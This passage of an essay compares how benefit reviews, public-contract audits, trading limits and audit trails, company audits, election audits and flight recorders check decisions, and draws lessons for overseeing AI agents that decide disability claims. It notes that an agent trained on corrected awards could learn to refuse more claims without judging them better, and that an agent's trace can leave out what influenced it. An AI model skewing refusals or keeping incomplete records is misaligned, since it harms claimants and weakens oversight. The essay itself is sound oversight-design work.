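The gap may also affect how examiners decide. An examiner with a doubtful claim knows that an award has about an even chance of going to a federal reviewer. The Social Security Administration wrote in its 2022 report that feedback from the reviews makes examiners more thorough and accurate. That feedback could also make them more willing to deny claims, but the agency's annual reports on the reviews don't measure whether it does.

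The risk is greater with an AI agent. If the agency trained the agent on the returned files, almost every correction to an outcome would change an award to a refusal. The agent could learn to refuse more claims without learning to tell good claims from bad ones.

A review of refusals would also appear as a loss in the agency's accounts, even if every correction were right. The $919 million consists of benefits that the government will not have to pay, whereas correcting a wrong refusal makes the government pay more.

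### Public spending

The 1977 Lima Declaration, issued by the international organisation of national audit offices, accepts that auditing spending before it happens can prevent damage, but warns that this creates a great deal of work and blurs responsibility. An audit afterwards leaves responsibility with the official who spent the money.

Italy and Portugal still use both approval and audit. Italy's constitution requires the Court of Audit to check that government acts are legal before they take effect. A 1994 law limited this check to certain kinds of act, including major planning decisions and larger state contracts. The ministry sends the act and its supporting papers, and the court compares them with the law and the budget rules. In October 2025 the court refused to register the government's approval of a €13.5 billion bridge between Sicily and the mainland, partly over European rules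 on the environment and public contracts.

A refusal is not always final. If the cabinet insists, the court may have to register the act "with reservation" and inform parliament. The act then takes effect, but the dispute becomes public.

Under an Italian law of 2000, an act takes effect 60 days after the court receives it if the court has not ruled. This protects public works from a slow court, but copying the rule for an AI agent would be dangerous. The agent could produce drafts faster than any office could read them, and most could then be approved by default.

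Under a 2009 law, the court's approval of an act also generally protects the official responsible from a later claim of gross negligence on the points the court examined. Punishing someone for following the court's ruling would be unfair, but this protection means that a mistaken approval weakens the later audit. The Lima Declaration warned about this blurring of responsibility.

Portugal's Court of Auditors has a more graduated system. A 2020 amendment set the general threshold for prior approval at €750,000. Between that and €950,000, a contract can start before the court approves it, but the public body cannot pay until it does. Above €950,000, the contract has no effect until the court approves it, except in some urgent cases. The court can refuse approval if the contract is void, has no budgeted funds, or breaks the law in a way that could change its financial result.

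Holding back only the payment is a useful idea for agents. The disability agent could keep collecting records and booking examinations while an official reviews its draft refusal, as long as any earlier step that could itself do harm has its own approval.

Most audit of public spending happens after the money is spent. The European Court of Auditors examines a sample of payments from the EU budget and estimates what share broke the rules. Its estimate was 5.6% for 2023 and 3.6% for 2024. The auditors can project from the sample to the whole budget, whereas Italy's and Portugal's checks can't provide such an estimate for the smaller contracts they leave out. The European Commission and national authorities can then recover money, which is usually practical when the recipient is a government or a company. Back payment works much less well for a person who has gone without a benefit for two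 years and lost a home.

### Securities trading

Computers place most orders on US stock markets, too fast for a person to approve each one. Brokers instead set trading limits in advance, and software enforces them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made pre-trade checks compulsory in 2010. Its Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with direct access to a market, including those that let customers use it. According to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published in the Federal Register, these brokers' controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The broker chooses the thresholds, and the software compares every order with them before it reaches the market.

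The collapse of Knight Capital, a large broker, shows why these limits exist. On 1 August 2012, Knight's order-routing software malfunctioned after a faulty update. According to the SEC, it made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million. Exchanges can cancel obviously mistaken trades, but they cancelled Knight's in only six stocks.

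The SEC found that, before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, and that nobody acted on them that day. The emails recorded the error before the harm occurred, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and no one had a duty to read them.

The rule was already in force, and the SEC charged Knight with breaking it. Limits also fail if brokers set them too high. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds, could not document why their thresholds were reasonable, or changed them during the day without proper approval. It also criticises firms that rely on several separate controls and never look at the total.

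A benefits office could copy the basic method cheaply, with software that suspends the disability agent if the agent refuses twice as many claims in an hour as usual. This might catch a faulty update like Knight's within an hour, but it would miss any single wrong refusal and any steady bias that was already present when the office measured the usual rate.

#### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The audit half of the system is the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT. The SEC required it after the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share indices briefly lost nearly $1 trillion, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

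Brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail. They record when someone placed an order, where it went, and whether anyone changed, cancelled or executed it. Software then links these events into one history of each order. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), no other source gives regulators order-level information across markets.

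The cancelled orders matter because of "spoofing", in which a trader places orders they don't intend to complete to mislead others about demand. An older reporting system contains only completed trades, so investigators cannot use it to detect spoofing. For the same reason, Nian and colleagues asked for agent logs to include failed and blocked attempts.

Keeping a complete record of a market is expensive. The trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, about ten times the yearly number its designers expected in 2016. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, which is still only about $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

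Privacy concerns and cost have reduced what the audit trail contains. It no longer holds customers' names or addresses. Investigators can follow one customer's trades under an artificial identifier, but must ask the broker who the customer is. In March the SEC (2026) also allowed the operators to delete data older than three years. An agency keeping records of AI agents would face the same pressures, and any medical files in those records would be more sensitive than share orders.

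On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the trail from the exchanges and FINRA and to pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same information. Existing reporting duties continue while the proposal is pending, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, and the public has 60 days from publication to comment.

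The trail does not stop trades, but it helps investigators prove misconduct. CNA reports that the SEC cited the trail's data in a case about an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders. The threat of such a case may deter a trader from cheating, but it would not have helped Knight, because the problem there was faulty software rather than fraud.

### Company accounts

The yearly audit of a listed company reviews transactions that have already happened, but it is also a form of approval because it comes before investors receive the audited accounts. Regulators inspect some of the auditors' work after publication. These inspections depend on the auditor's own file, so the rules on what goes into it are unusually detailed.

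In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for audit records. Its standard *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

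Several of its other requirements would improve an AI agent's record:

- The file must include information the auditor identified on significant issues that contradicts the final conclusion, and must document how the team resolved its disagreements.
- The auditors must finish the necessary work, and supervisors their reviews, before the firm releases its report.
- The firm must close the file within 14 days of the release and keep it for seven years.
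- After closing the file, nobody may delete anything. People may add material, with the date, their name and the reason.
- If it later appears that some work may not have been done, the firm must show with persuasive evidence that it was. An oral explanation alone is not enough.

Auditors used to have 45 days to close the file (Federal Register, 2024). Bramwell explains in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that a shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter the file improperly. An agent's software could close its record within seconds.

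The requirement to keep contradictory evidence would be especially valuable in the warehouse worker's case. If the agent had read both the consultant's report and the scan, the record would have to include the scan and explain why the agent gave the report more weight. But the standard covers only information that the auditor "has identified". A court can question a human auditor under oath about a contradiction the auditor noticed, but no documentation rule can fill in what influenced a model if its trace leaves that out.

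#### What the inspections find

The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the inspectors judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts may still have been correct, so in the terms used for AI agents, the published figure is a rate of departures, not of wrong determinations.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures for the six largest firms:

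| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The first four firms, the Big Four, audit the companies that make up about 80% of the market's value. Their combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year. Inspectors chose most of the audits because they looked risky, so these percentages do not estimate the share of all audits that are deficient. The rate was much higher for brokerage firms, where inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

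CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement in inspection results at 1 in 14,000. It raises the question of whether the firms did better work or the PCAOB, their regulator, became more lenient. Since the start of 2025, the SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge findings in a draft report before publication, and those challenges are confidential by law.

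Any answer is speculative, according to the article. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, which could be true, though the improvement had begun a year earlier. Inspectors may also have chosen different kinds of audit to review. Stricter auditors and laxer inspectors both lower the published rates, so the rates alone cannot show why they fell.

If an agency reported fewer departures by its AI agent each year, outsiders would have the same doubt. The agency could remove some of that doubt by having reviewers re-examine a fixed set of old files every year. If the reviewers found fewer faults in the same files, their standard would have changed.

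### Elections

An election audit can use a sample and still take place before the result takes effect. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots after machines count the votes but before the result is certified. Colorado held the first statewide audits of this kind in November 2017.

In the most efficient version, people read each sampled ballot and compare it with the machine's record of that ballot. If the sample provides strong enough evidence that the announced winner really won, the audit stops. Otherwise, officials draw more ballots and, if necessary, count every ballot by hand. The full hand count replaces the machine result.

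The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. Let $m$ be the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. With a risk limit of 10% and no discrepancies in the sample, the officials need to examine about

$$n \approx \frac{4.8}{m}$$

ballots. If the winner leads by 20,000 votes out of a million, $m$ is 0.02 and 240 ballots are enough. If the lead is only 2,000 votes, it takes 2,400.

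This follows from the same sampling arithmetic as spot checks. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two, so to create a false lead of 20,000, the machines must have misread at least 10,000 ballots, or 1% of the total. The chance that 240 random ballots include none of those is $0.99^{240}$, or about 9%. The total number of ballots doesn't affect this calculation, so ten million ballots with the same percentage lead would also need a sample of about 240.

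Some places cannot match a paper ballot to its machine record, so officials there use only the votes on the sampled ballots. On average they need roughly $4.6/m^2$ ballots, where $m$ is the lead as a fraction of the vote. For a lead of 2%, that is about 11,500 ballots, compared with 240 where ballots can be matched to their records. This difference is a good argument for records that let an auditor check one item at a time.

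When the lead is very small, sampling stops being worthwhile. In November 2020 Georgia counted all of its roughly five million presidential ballots by hand because the candidates were about 0.3 percentage points apart. The count confirmed the winner and turned up several thousand ballots that counties had left out.

Election audits depend on paper ballots that voters mark, or can at least check, and that the counting software cannot change afterwards. If officials lose ballots or cannot show where they have been, even a perfect sample proves little. In a benefit claim, the closest equivalent to the paper ballot is outside evidence, such as the hospital's own copy of a scan, rather than the agent's log.

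Elections also differ from benefits decisions in what counts as success. An election has one result, so if machines misread 0.1% of ballots and the lead is 2%, the right person still takes office. Each benefits claim has its own result, so an agency can't excuse a small error rate by pointing to the overall outcome.

An agency could still borrow the timing by holding a week's 10,000 notices, checking 299 at random, and mailing the batch only if none was wrong. If 1% or more of the batch were wrong and the reviewers recognised every error, there would be at least a 95% chance of finding one and stopping the batch. This would delay the notices by a few days but protect thousands of people from a faulty update. Up to about 100 people could still receive a wrong notice from a batch that passed.

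### Aviation

Flight recorders are probably the best-known audit records, and people often propose a "black box" for AI. A large airliner carries two recorders. One stores at least 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control movements, and on newer American airliners it records at least 88 kinds. The other records sound in the cockpit.

A flight recorder plays no part in flying the aircraft. After an accident, investigators compare the recording with how the aircraft and crew should have behaved, and recommend changes to designs, procedures or training. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules on accident investigation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

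The loss of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 illustrates that limit. The evening before, a faulty sensor had caused software on the same Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. Their note to the mechanics mentioned disagreeing instruments but not the continuous stall warning or the switches they had used. The flight recorder held all of this, but airlines do not normally read recorders between flights. The next morning, a different crew encountered the same fault and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

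Investigators recovered the data recorder three days later, and their preliminary report in November described the repeated nose-down movements. The American regulator had already told airlines how crews should respond. The 737 MAX stayed in service until March 2019, when a second one crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. Investigators got the information quickly from the recorder, but people still had to decide what action it justified.

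Even good recording equipment can lose evidence for simple reasons. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio. Nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the event. European rules already required 25-hour recorders on new large aircraft.

Many airlines analyse data from ordinary flights, not just accidents, to find events such as unstable approaches. In the United States, airlines do this voluntarily, and the regulator generally agrees not to use the data to punish them. This gives pilots less reason to resist the recording. A similar agreement would be harder to justify for benefit decisions, because a refused claimant has a right to a remedy and may need the same record to get it.

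### When a field chooses approval first

These choices depend on how long a decision can wait as well as on how permanent the harm is. A crash does permanent harm, but no official approves a pilot's movements during a flight. Trading and aviation move too fast for anyone to approve each action, so approvals come earlier and are more general. Brokers set limits before trading begins, and aviation regulators certify aircraft designs and license pilots before anyone boards. Contracts, disability awards and election results can wait days or weeks, so a person or a court examines the individual case.

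A refusal notice could also wait for review. The disability agent may reach its answer in a minute, but the claimant does not need it that fast, and the agency's human staff take months. Reviewing the agent's decisions in advance would be expensive but possible, although comparisons with trading can make it seem impossible.

Money has also influenced which decisions need review before they take effect. Reviews of disability awards and large public contracts stop payments that the state should not make. Refusals save the state money, and fewer rules require advance review of them. Doctors' reviews of insurance refusals are an exception, though Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches, which shows that such a requirement can amount to very little. An agency that wants to protect claimants would need to review the agent's refusals ahead of its approvals.

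The comparison with AI agents is weakest where a field relies on a professional's personal stake. An auditor can lose the right to practise, and a pilot is on board the plane, so their records and judgements are more credible. An AI agent has no such stake, so the incentive has to come from the company that runs it.

Copies of an agent also run the same software, as aircraft of the same model do, so a fault in one may affect them all. One recording from a 737 MAX was therefore a warning about the whole fleet. Likewise, an agency that finds a serious fault in one of the disability agent's determinations has good reason to suspend that version of the agent while it investigates, though it could hardly suspend its entire human staff over one official's mistake.

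The table sets out the six fields, with separate rows where a field uses different checks at different times.

| Field and check | Reference structure | Who makes the record | Share examined | Before or after effect | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disability awards | Five-step sequence and agency manual | State examiner | 51.3% of awards in 2024; no similar minimum for refusals | Before payment | The award, before any money moves |
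| Public contracts and acts: Italy and Portugal | Law and budget rules | The ministry or other public body | The kinds of act, or sizes of contract, that the law lists | Before full effect | The act or contract, usually before payment |
| EU spending: later audit | EU and national spending rules | The bodies that pay and receive the money | A sample of payments | After | The payment, if the recipient can return it |
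| Trading: limits | Thresholds that the broker sets | The broker's software | Every order | Before | Nothing to undo if the software blocks the order |
| Trading: Consolidated Audit Trail | Securities law and exchange rules | Brokers and exchanges | All reportable orders recorded; investigators study some | After | Seldom the trade; a court can take the profit |
| Company accounts: yearly audit | Accounting rules | The company, with a separate file by the auditor | Mostly samples of transactions | After the transactions, before publication | Errors in the accounts |
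| Company accounts: inspection | PCAOB standards | The auditor | 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025 | After publication | The company can correct its accounts, but investors have already traded |
| Elections: risk-limiting audit | The votes on paper ballots | Voters | Depends on the winner's lead; all ballots if necessary | After the count, before certification | The whole result |
| Aviation: flight recorders | Proper behaviour of aircraft and crew | Instruments on board | Serious accidents, and many airlines' routine flights | After | Nothing on that flight; designs and training can change |
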